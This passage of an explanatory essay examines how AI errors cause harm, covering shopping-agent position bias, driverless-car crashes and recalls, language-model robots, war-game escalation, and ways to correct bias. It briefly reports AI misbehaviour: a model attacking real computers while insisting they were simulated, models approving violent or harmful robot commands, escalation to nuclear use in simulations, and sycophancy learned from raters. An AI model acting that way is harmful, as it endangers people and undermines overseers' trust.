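| Third | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Fourth | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Whole top row | 77% | 74% | 59% | 70% |

Mixing models helps only where their biases differ. If Claude Sonnet 4 made all the purchases, the product in the second position would sell more than twice its fair share. With an equal mix of models, that advantage would mostly disappear, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini don't favour that position. But all three models favour the top row, so mixing them would leave most of the top row's advantage intact.

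Telling the agents to ignore position removed little of the effect. The effect also persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page, though the favoured places in the list differed between models. Like the preference for first offers in Microsoft's simulated market, this could distort competition between sellers. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 becoming less likely to choose it. With Gemini, the seller could raise its price by only 17%.

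People also favour products near the top of a page, so this kind of bias may not be new. But a million people differ in how strongly they are biased, and they don't all change their habits on the same day. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales in the mock shop shifted substantially between products. If one such model shopped for most customers, a seller could lose much of its business overnight because of an update, even though its product, price and customers' tastes hadn't changed.

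The experiment simplified shopping, since the agents saw only eight products and could not open pages with more detail. The models date from 2025, and later ones may have different preferences. Sellers would also respond to the agents' preferences. When another AI rewrote a product's description once, the product's market share in the mock shop rose by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but the most successful one added almost 24 points. A seller who finds a phrase that sways one copy of a model can use it on every customer whose agent runs that model.

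## What changes when the error moves physical things?

A wrong valuation does no harm until somebody lends money on it, but when a machine acts on an error, the harm can come within seconds and may be permanent. Nobody can undo a collision the way Railway restored the PocketOS database or the exchanges cancelled 20,000 trades after the flash crash.

Machines also take time to stop. For a vehicle,

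stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

A faster computer cannot shorten the time a car spends braking. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs 29 metres to stop, and doubling the speed quadruples that distance. The car also travels another 20 metres for each second that passes before the brakes come on.

The lender chose to use its valuation program, but a pedestrian has usually not agreed to take part in a trial of driverless cars. She may also be making a mistake of her own when she encounters one. The car, in turn, may be unable to check the most important facts. A coding agent can look up whether two environments share a disk, but a car's sensors may not cover the ground beneath it.

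Stopping is not always safe. A lender loses some business if it halts its program, but a car that stops in front of a fire engine may delay it long enough for somebody to lose their home.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

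The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, over three times the distance the car needed to stop. But the software kept changing how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
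| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software treated a newly labelled object as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would move as such objects normally do, which for vehicles and bicycles meant following their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

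The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause to prevent false alarms from making its cars brake violently. During the pause the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. It could have stopped from 43 mph in about 21 metres on that road, so full braking at once might just have avoided the pedestrian, and would at least have made the impact much gentler.

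Uber limited its self-driving car's automatic braking to less than the car could manage. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to make the collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the companies expected the two systems to interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of its braking system, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

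The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about a second before it. She had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving, and a long run of uneventful trips makes it hard for anyone to keep watching.

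The operator's inattention was an ordinary human error, and so was the designers' assumption that people cross at crosswalks. But the software also discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed her label, which has no obvious human counterpart. A driver who takes a dim shape for a car and then for a bicycle still knows that it has been moving across the road. Engineers had chosen the one-second pause in advance, though it looks like hesitation. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

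### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by engineers at Exponent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, yet the reports are still quite damaging to the company.

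The woman had first walked across the taxi's lane. While she was in it, the taxi more than doubled its speed, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where traffic blocked her way. The taxi's software now predicted that her path would cross that of the car beside the taxi, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. The taxi's camera recorded the collision, and the taxi drove on at about 18 mph.

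A woman entered the lane of a Cruise driverless taxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the taxi did not send a braking command for another half second. Cruise has described the impact as unavoidable, yet Exponent calculated that braking immediately would have prevented it. They disagree largely over whether to judge the taxi against a human driver or a computer. A human could not have reacted that fast, but a computer could have, and fast reactions are one of the main safety advantages companies claim for driverless cars.

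The front bumper struck her first, but the software registered a side impact, partly because the taxi's own body blocked its laser sensors' view of her. What the taxi did next depended on this error. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that its cars chose their response based on the type of collision, and that in many cases they pulled out of traffic. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi was already in the lane beside the kerb but did not register this because of a location error.

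The taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, which was quick for people, but the taxi was already moving. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. The taxi finally stopped because a wheel spun against her body, which triggered a response to poor traction. Without that response, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

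Like the coding and security agents, the car acted on a plausible guess and carried on despite signs that it was wrong, as people also do. But driving on added to her injuries, and a person would probably not have done it. Exponent conceded that an attentive driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have found out what before continuing. Speeding up towards somebody who should be out of the way in time, as the car did earlier, is far more common among human drivers.

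If the taxi had waited for its remote staff to check, it would only have blocked one lane briefly. With a person possibly under the car, the wait would be worthwhile even if the taxi's first reading were nearly always right.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have such a collision about every 105 days at the higher rate and every three years at the lower one.

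### When stopping is the hazard

Engineers call the state that the taxi was programmed to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is not necessarily the least dangerous option. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to leave the road so readily because they had drawn heavy criticism for blocking it.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the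 answers came late, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already jammed.

Each request was reasonable, and on a normal day the system would have coped. Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute from its cars and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Remote staff are therefore a good safeguard against faults that affect one car at a time, but a poor one when something affects every car at once.

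ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that must be a count of stoppages, since Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking the route of firefighters on their way to two fires.

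Waymo halted its whole fleet at human speed. At 4 p.m. it told reporters that it was still operating. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The company suspended the service at 6, but the cars already on the road still needed a place to go.

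A better rule for dark traffic lights would not prepare robotaxis for other kinds of emergency. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) describes how Waymo cars idling in gridlock over the July holiday in 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road. In November, Waymo reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded the streets and then paused the service, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi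 service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

### One update, three thousand cars

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a change to its software. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained why some of its cars stopped and then drove on. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the US road safety regulator.)

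The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to clear the road. A flustered driver might make the same mistake out of courtesy, but here it came from the interaction of two pieces of software and affected 3,067 vehicles.

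The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October and finished installing a fix on 17 November. Each car reacted in fractions of a second, but stopping the error took eight weeks, most of which went on recognising a pattern and finding its cause. Once the fix was ready, it reached every car in 12 days, faster than any company could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

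The fix did not end the violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents that the regulator identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. That does not by itself show that the fix was ineffective, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before it, while the period since then could be as long as a year. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next twelve, two thirds would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.7. The inquiry has yet to establish the cause of the later cases.

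Waymo has replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo said in January that none of the incidents in Austin, Texas, had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

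At least one of the later violations had a different cause, an error introduced by the human check. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. These findings, from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary.

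Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults that every car shared. On faster roads, its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June, NHTSA (2026) announced the recall of 3,871 cars that might drive into closed motorway construction zones at speed.

### Robots that follow a language model

Robots controlled by language models are a more direct test of whether errors inherited from human text can do physical harm. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked several models how a robot should treat people described by traits such as religion, nationality or disability, and which commands it should accept. One model proposed that the robot show disgust to people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. Models also approved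 commands to take away a person's wheelchair or cane, and one accepted a command to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers.

The first of these results is prejudice rather than a cognitive bias, though it very probably comes from human writing. The wheelchair error probably doesn't copy a common human mistake, because few people would think it acceptable to take a wheelchair from its user. The model may have treated the wheelchair as an object to be moved and failed to connect it with the person who needs it.

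The models in these tests only answered in text, and no robot moved. A real robot might have other safeguards, or might fail at the task. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to physical action by having models plan household tasks in a simulated home. Even the most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks. Both sets of tests used models that are old by 2026 standards.

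In 2025, clumsiness still limited what robots directed by language models could do. *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test by the company Andon Labs, had language models direct a robot vacuum cleaner around an office on errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot completed 95%. A robot that fails at simple errands can't do much damage either, so refusing bad commands matters more as robots become more competent. Thousands of driverless taxis are already in use, and there are public records of their recalls and investigations. Evidence about robots directed by language models still comes mainly from tests such as *Butter-Bench*.

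### Missiles and simulated wars

Weapons can cause physical harm while leaving their operators very little time to think. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system did not pick up the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them and fired.

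A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the system worked largely automatically, that its crews had learned to trust it, and that friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If there were 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, and the system mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise four false alarms for every true one, even though it was right about 99.9% of the aircraft. A crew that hears only how accurate the system is will trust each alarm too much, much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants ignored the mix of engineers and lawyers. In this case the human error was made by the people who relied on the machine's wrong label.

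*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used simulated crises to study what language models might do with such decisions. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing each turn from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races but seldom used nuclear weapons.

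Kenneth Payne of King's College London found much higher rates with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive in games with a deadline, which is reminiscent of people under time pressure.

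The 95% rate depends on the scenario, on what counts as winning and on which actions the menu offers. Nobody in the game dies, and a real leader has advisers, allies and officers who may refuse an order. The rate is therefore not the chance that such a model would start a nuclear war. The two studies also used different scenarios, rules for winning, menus and models, so we can't conclude from the higher rate that newer models are more warlike. The models don't seem to be copying how leaders have behaved, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Their choices may be closer to how people write about such crises, in fiction and in books on strategy.

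A model may also act differently when it recognises a game, but models can't reliably tell a game from a real event. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers while maintaining that they were simulated. A model that made the same mistake about a real crisis might act as these models did in their games.

### Where the human part lies

As far as investigators have established, none of the physical harm in these cases came from a machine that had learned a human error of judgement. People made plenty of errors themselves, at Tempe, in the Patriot crews and in the remote answer about the school bus. The machines' faults were mostly ones that any automation can have, such as lost data, blocked sensors and rules that did not fit the situation.

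Cruise's learned model for predicting the pedestrian's path is the most likely exception, because it may have learned its confidence from human traffic, though neither commissioned report traces it to that source. The tests of language models provide closer examples of inherited error, but a vacuum cleaner was the only thing that moved in those tests.

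## Are human-like errors more dangerous than other errors?

Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her label, which no human driver would do. A program that follows the list price makes a mistake that estate agents also make. Whether human-like errors are more dangerous than strange ones depends on three quantities:

harm = number of errors × share that nobody catches × harm per uncaught error.

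Most of the disagreement is about the share that nobody catches.

### Errors that look right to a reviewer

A human reviewer may make the same mistake as the system and so fail to catch it. Suppose 5% of a program's house valuations are badly wrong and a reviewer normally misses one in five of those, so that 1% of all valuations are wrong and get through. If the list price caused the errors, the reviewer has probably seen it too, and list prices have swayed even experienced estate agents. If she now misses four in five, 4% get through. Hardly anyone would approve a loan on a family house valued at $12. Developers also tend to fix absurd errors early, so the errors left after months of use are more likely to be plausible.

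Human-like errors are harder to notice when the system gives familiar reasons for them. A reviewer who would have mentioned the new kitchen herself has little reason to question an explanation that mentions it. Language models can also write fluent reasons for strange errors, but a reader who follows football will notice if a model calls Lionel Messi a basketball player.

The third argument is that many institutional safeguards against human error assume a human pace. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists some safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff count the surgical instruments, and courts hear appeals. If 2% of borrowers appeal against a valuation, a program that values 10 houses an hour produces one appeal every five hours. At 3,600 houses an hour, it produces 72 appeals an hour, and if each takes an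 appraiser an hour, the lender needs 72 appraisers to keep up. But the lender would need just as many if the errors were bizarre, so this argument is about speed rather than human likeness.

### Errors that nobody thought to test for

Schneier and Sanders think human-like mistakes are easier to manage, because existing safeguards can catch them. They worry more about the other mistakes language models make. A person who is bad at calculus tends to get calculus questions wrong and will often admit to not knowing, but Schneier and Sanders suggest that a model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus.

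Scattered errors take more work to find. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 20 are answers to the 100 hardest questions, a reviewer who checks those 100 answers finds every error. If the errors are spread evenly across all 1,000, she finds two on average.

The essay dates from January 2025, and later evidence suggests that errors are less scattered than that. The models Avena and colleagues tested did much worse on counterintuitive probability exercises than on standard ones. Still, people would not think to check every weak spot, and few reviewers would expect a model to do worse on a logic puzzle because its main character is called Bob.

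Familiar errors are easier to test for because psychologists have spent decades cataloguing them. Malberg's team could turn 30 known biases into a benchmark, and a lender can test for anchoring in minutes by changing the list price. A tester could have found the fault in Uber's software only by thinking to check what happened to an object's history when its label changed.

Human-like errors are harder to spot in a single answer but easier to find with a deliberate test. A lender that relies on people reading valuations to catch errors is at more risk from anchoring than from less human-like faults. If it runs paired tests for all the known biases, its main worry should be the faults those tests don't cover.

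In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Schneier and Sanders propose two lines of research, one to make models err more like people and one to build new safeguards for the errors models tend to make. The first would help only where existing safeguards can keep up and reviewers wouldn't make the same error.

### Building in human limits on purpose

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, went further and proposed human weaknesses as a safety measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the full range of tasks people can. They feared that people could lose control of an AGI that greatly exceeded human ability, and recommended limiting it to the level of an average person or below.

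Some of the limits concern hardware. They would give the system a working memory of two or three items and make it take longer over harder choices, as people do. If the delay is proportional to the information in the choice, picking from eight equally likely options (3 bits) takes three times as long as picking from two (1 bit). Another limit would cap storage at 10 gigabytes, on the grounds that a system with more could keep something close to a full copy of Wikipedia and would be unsafe. That cap now looks too low, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and models of that size have not escaped human control.

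They also listed 14 cognitive biases that might make an AGI safer. Later incidents and experiments give reasons to doubt some of them.

| Bias | Benefit they expected | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy (underestimating what a plan will take) | The system could not plan a successful takeover | It would also plan its legitimate work badly |
| Confirmation bias | It would keep finding reasons to help people | Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to think its real targets were simulated |
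| Spotlight effect (overestimating how many people are watching) | It would behave the same with or without supervision | Models that thought they were in a supervised exercise attacked real systems |
| Omission bias | It would treat harmful actions as much worse than doing nothing | Waymo's waiting cars got in the way of emergency services |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy ran no experiments. They warned that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour, and conceded that a system so heavily limited might not be generally intelligent and that the approach cannot make a superintelligence safe.

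Their most persuasive argument is the one for hesitation. They cite research suggesting that people lean towards the less harmful of two mistakes, even if that means making it more often. Suppose an agent puts the chance that deleting a disk will destroy $50,000 of data at 0.1%. The expected loss is $50, and the deletion saves $100 of work, so it goes ahead. If the agent is overconfident and the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $500. An agent that made the same estimate but gave triple weight to harm from its own actions would put the loss at $150 and leave the disk alone, so its reluctance would make up for its overconfidence.

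But if the first estimate was correct, the same reluctance means missing an average gain of $50 each time. Hesitation therefore helps when a wrong action does far more harm than a delay and the system underestimates its risks. It would have helped at PocketOS and in the case of the woman under the Cruise taxi. At Tempe, however, the system hesitated for one second before braking, which made the collision worse.

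### When a rule of thumb is not an error

Calling a heuristic an error assumes that a better method was available. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that heuristics usually work but stressed their systematic failures. Gigerenzer (2024), a psychologist who describes himself as a contestant in this dispute, argues in *The rationality wars* that many of these supposed failures are sensible responses to an uncertain world.

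Part of the dispute is about the experiments. In the engineer and lawyer problem, Tversky and Kahneman's participants were supposed to believe the sketches were drawn at random from a pool, but the researchers had made them up. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues let people draw from a real urn, most of the error disappeared. The Linda mistake also mostly disappears when people judge how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. A test for bias can therefore measure a reaction to odd wording, and this could happen with a language model too.

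The deeper disagreement is about norms. Gigerenzer holds that Bayes' rule suits "small worlds" such as roulette, where people know all the possible outcomes. In most important decisions they don't, and a simple rule may then predict better than a complex method because it may have much less variance, despite more bias. Suppose a simple rule undervalues houses by $10,000 on average, with a scatter of $5,000 around that. Its typical error is about $11,200 (the square root of 10,000² + 5,000²). A complex program fitted to a few past sales has no average error but a scatter of $15,000, so its typical error is larger. With nine times as many sales, the program's scatter might shrink to $5,000, which would make it more accurate than the simple rule.

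Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the illusions were real, and accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", or refusing to say what correct judgement is. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, his position is milder. He accepts that norms for judging single cases exist, but complains that other researchers took them for granted. Kahneman also called the evidence that people really use Gigerenzer's simple rules "thin and contested", in a passage Collins reproduces in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*. Whether people use these rules matters for psychology, but an engineer only needs to know whether a rule works.

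Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Its first version combined 45 variables selected from 50 million search queries, and it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then increased the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with a rule that needs no search data:

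forecast for this week = last week's reported share.

Gigerenzer was one of the researchers. Between 2007 and 2015, the simple rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google's model by 0.38. Those figures use the revised official reports. With the reports first issued at the time, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42 points. Google's model had learned that flu comes in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. News stories may also have led healthy people to search for symptoms. The simple rule didn't use seasons or searches, and it caught up with any change within a week or so.

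*Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (Castle, 2021) points out that the same rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If the share of visits doubles each week from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%, the rule forecasts 1%, 2% and 4% for the last three weeks. Each forecast is half the true figure, and the error grows from 1 percentage point to 4. If the share instead jumped once from 2% to 5% and stayed there, only one forecast would be wrong.

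Castle, an Oxford economist, accepts that the rule beat Google's model but credits its adaptability, not its simplicity. Always forecasting the long-run average would be even simpler but usually useless. Katsikopoulos and his co-authors responded in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* with a rule that projects the latest trend. If that means adding the latest weekly change, the new rule would forecast 6% when the true figure is 8%, which is closer than the original rule's 4%. But if the share then fell back to 4%, the new rule would forecast 12% for that week, and the original rule 8%.

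Following list prices is a similar rule. It works while sellers set sensible prices, but once sellers learn that lenders' programs follow the list price, they have a reason to raise it. The rule then fails because so many lenders use it.

### Fewer crashes on average

A system's errors should also be compared with those of the people it replaces, and the best data come from driverless cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is the research institute of American motor insurers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The IIHS is therefore independent of Waymo, although Waymo supplied the mileage figures.

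IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding incidents too minor for people to report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. Chance typically moves a count of 64 by about 8, so it can't explain the gap. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymo crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% less often in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

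The comparison has flaws that could bias it in either direction. People fail to report about half of their crashes, so the true gap may be larger. But the human average is a fairly low standard because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and according to TechSpot, Waymo's cars drove on slower streets.

TechSpot adds that earlier studies came from Waymo itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that one of these, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In September 2026 Waymo published figures for 271.3 million miles, showing 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo had adjusted the human rate by 32% to allow for unreported crashes, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

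These results are evidence against the idea that unfamiliar errors are generally worse. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles, a kind of crash that distracted drivers easily cause, 91% less often than human drivers did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On these streets, replacing tired and inattentive people with machines that make stranger errors seems to have reduced harm overall.

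An AI system can cause less harm than humans on average but more in its worst year. Suppose human drivers in a city injure about 100 people a year and never more than 130. A driverless fleet injures 20 in a normal year, but in one year out of 50 a faulty update injures another 1,000 before the company stops it. The fleet's long-run average is 40 injuries a year, 60% below the human average, but its worst year has almost eight times as many injuries as the worst year for human drivers. A four-year study would have a 92% chance of missing such a year, and would then show an 80% reduction in injuries.

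Nobody knows whether any real fleet is like this. The IIHS data end in 2024, before the software release that caused Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, and crash rates don't include incidents such as an ambulance stuck behind a stalled taxi. Deaths are even harder to measure because American drivers have only roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would be expected to have about half a fatal crash in 50 million miles.

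Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge self-driving cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is a good way to judge average safety, but one incident can also reveal a fault that every car shares, as the Cruise collision did.

A company can also withdraw a whole fleet at once, sometimes before anyone gets hurt. In May 2026 Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to the Arizona Daily Star (2026), federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to motorway construction in Phoenix.

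### Would training remove a costly bias?

Developers train models to perform well, so training probably removes a bias when the errors it causes are common in training and a grader can detect them quickly. For example, a model earns no reward for a program that fails its tests, however good the model's reasoning sounds. This may partly explain why later GPT models stopped making many of the intuitive errors that earlier ones made on classic puzzles.

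Anchoring persisted in Kraishan's tests. Nobody has shown why, but there are at least two ways that training could fail to penalise it.

First, raters may share the bias. If a house worth $300,000 is listed at $340,000 and a rater's estimate moves 67% of the way to the list price, as in the field experiment on estate agents, she thinks the house is worth $326,800. A correct valuation looks $26,800 too low to her, and an equally anchored one looks right. Training on her ratings would teach the model to anchor. Raters who like being agreed with can teach sycophancy in much the same way.

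The second is that the harm may be too rare or come too late to affect training. Suppose a check costs one cent, and skipping it causes a $50,000 loss once in 100,000 tasks. Skipping the check then costs an average of 50 cents per task, fifty times as much as doing it. But a model that trains on 10,000 such tasks has a 90% chance of never encountering the loss. It would then learn only that the check costs a cent, and training that rewards efficiency would discourage the check.

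Delay has a similar effect even when the harm is common. A developer could train a valuation program on actual sale prices, which are known within months. But losses on bad loans may take years to appear, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model that caused them.

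## What makes such errors rarer or less costly?

If training leaves some harmful errors in place, people can still limit the damage. In the simple model of expected harm, cutting any one factor by 30% cuts the harm by 30%. That would be a good result for the share of wrong actions, but the time to stop can be cut much further. Halting the system automatically after a minute, instead of having a person halt it after an hour, cuts the harm by 98%.

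### Correcting the bias

The easiest method is to tell the model to avoid the bias. Huang and colleagues tried this in *CogBias* with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For questions of judgement, they told the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. The table shows how often the models' answers matched those they gave when the question contained no trigger for the bias. Of the 30 biases tested, it includes some of those that improved or worsened most.

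| Bias | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling winners too early and keeping losers too long) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to rewards that come soon) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

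Across all the judgement biases, the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that it interfered with heuristics that were working. The scoring may also overstate the drop, because an instruction that makes a model generally more cautious could move its answers away from the comparison answers without making them more biased.

Prompting worked much better against a shallower fault, a bias toward the first option listed. On opinion questions, the models picked that option 78% of the time, when chance would give 37%. Shuffling the options and telling the models so raised a score for ignoring position by about 40 points.

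Biases can also offset each other. Suppose an inflated list price raises a program's valuation by $20,000, while too much weight on a recent slump lowers it by $15,000. The valuation is $5,000 too high. If the developer removes only the anchoring to the list price, the valuation becomes $15,000 too low. The error has tripled, but a developer who tracked only the anchoring score would count the change as a success.

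Huang and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Llama and Qwen, much as Cox and colleagues did with smaller models. They recorded the activity on prompts that encouraged a rule of thumb and on matching prompts that warned against it, and averaged the difference, v. While the model answered, they replaced its activity h with

h − α × v,

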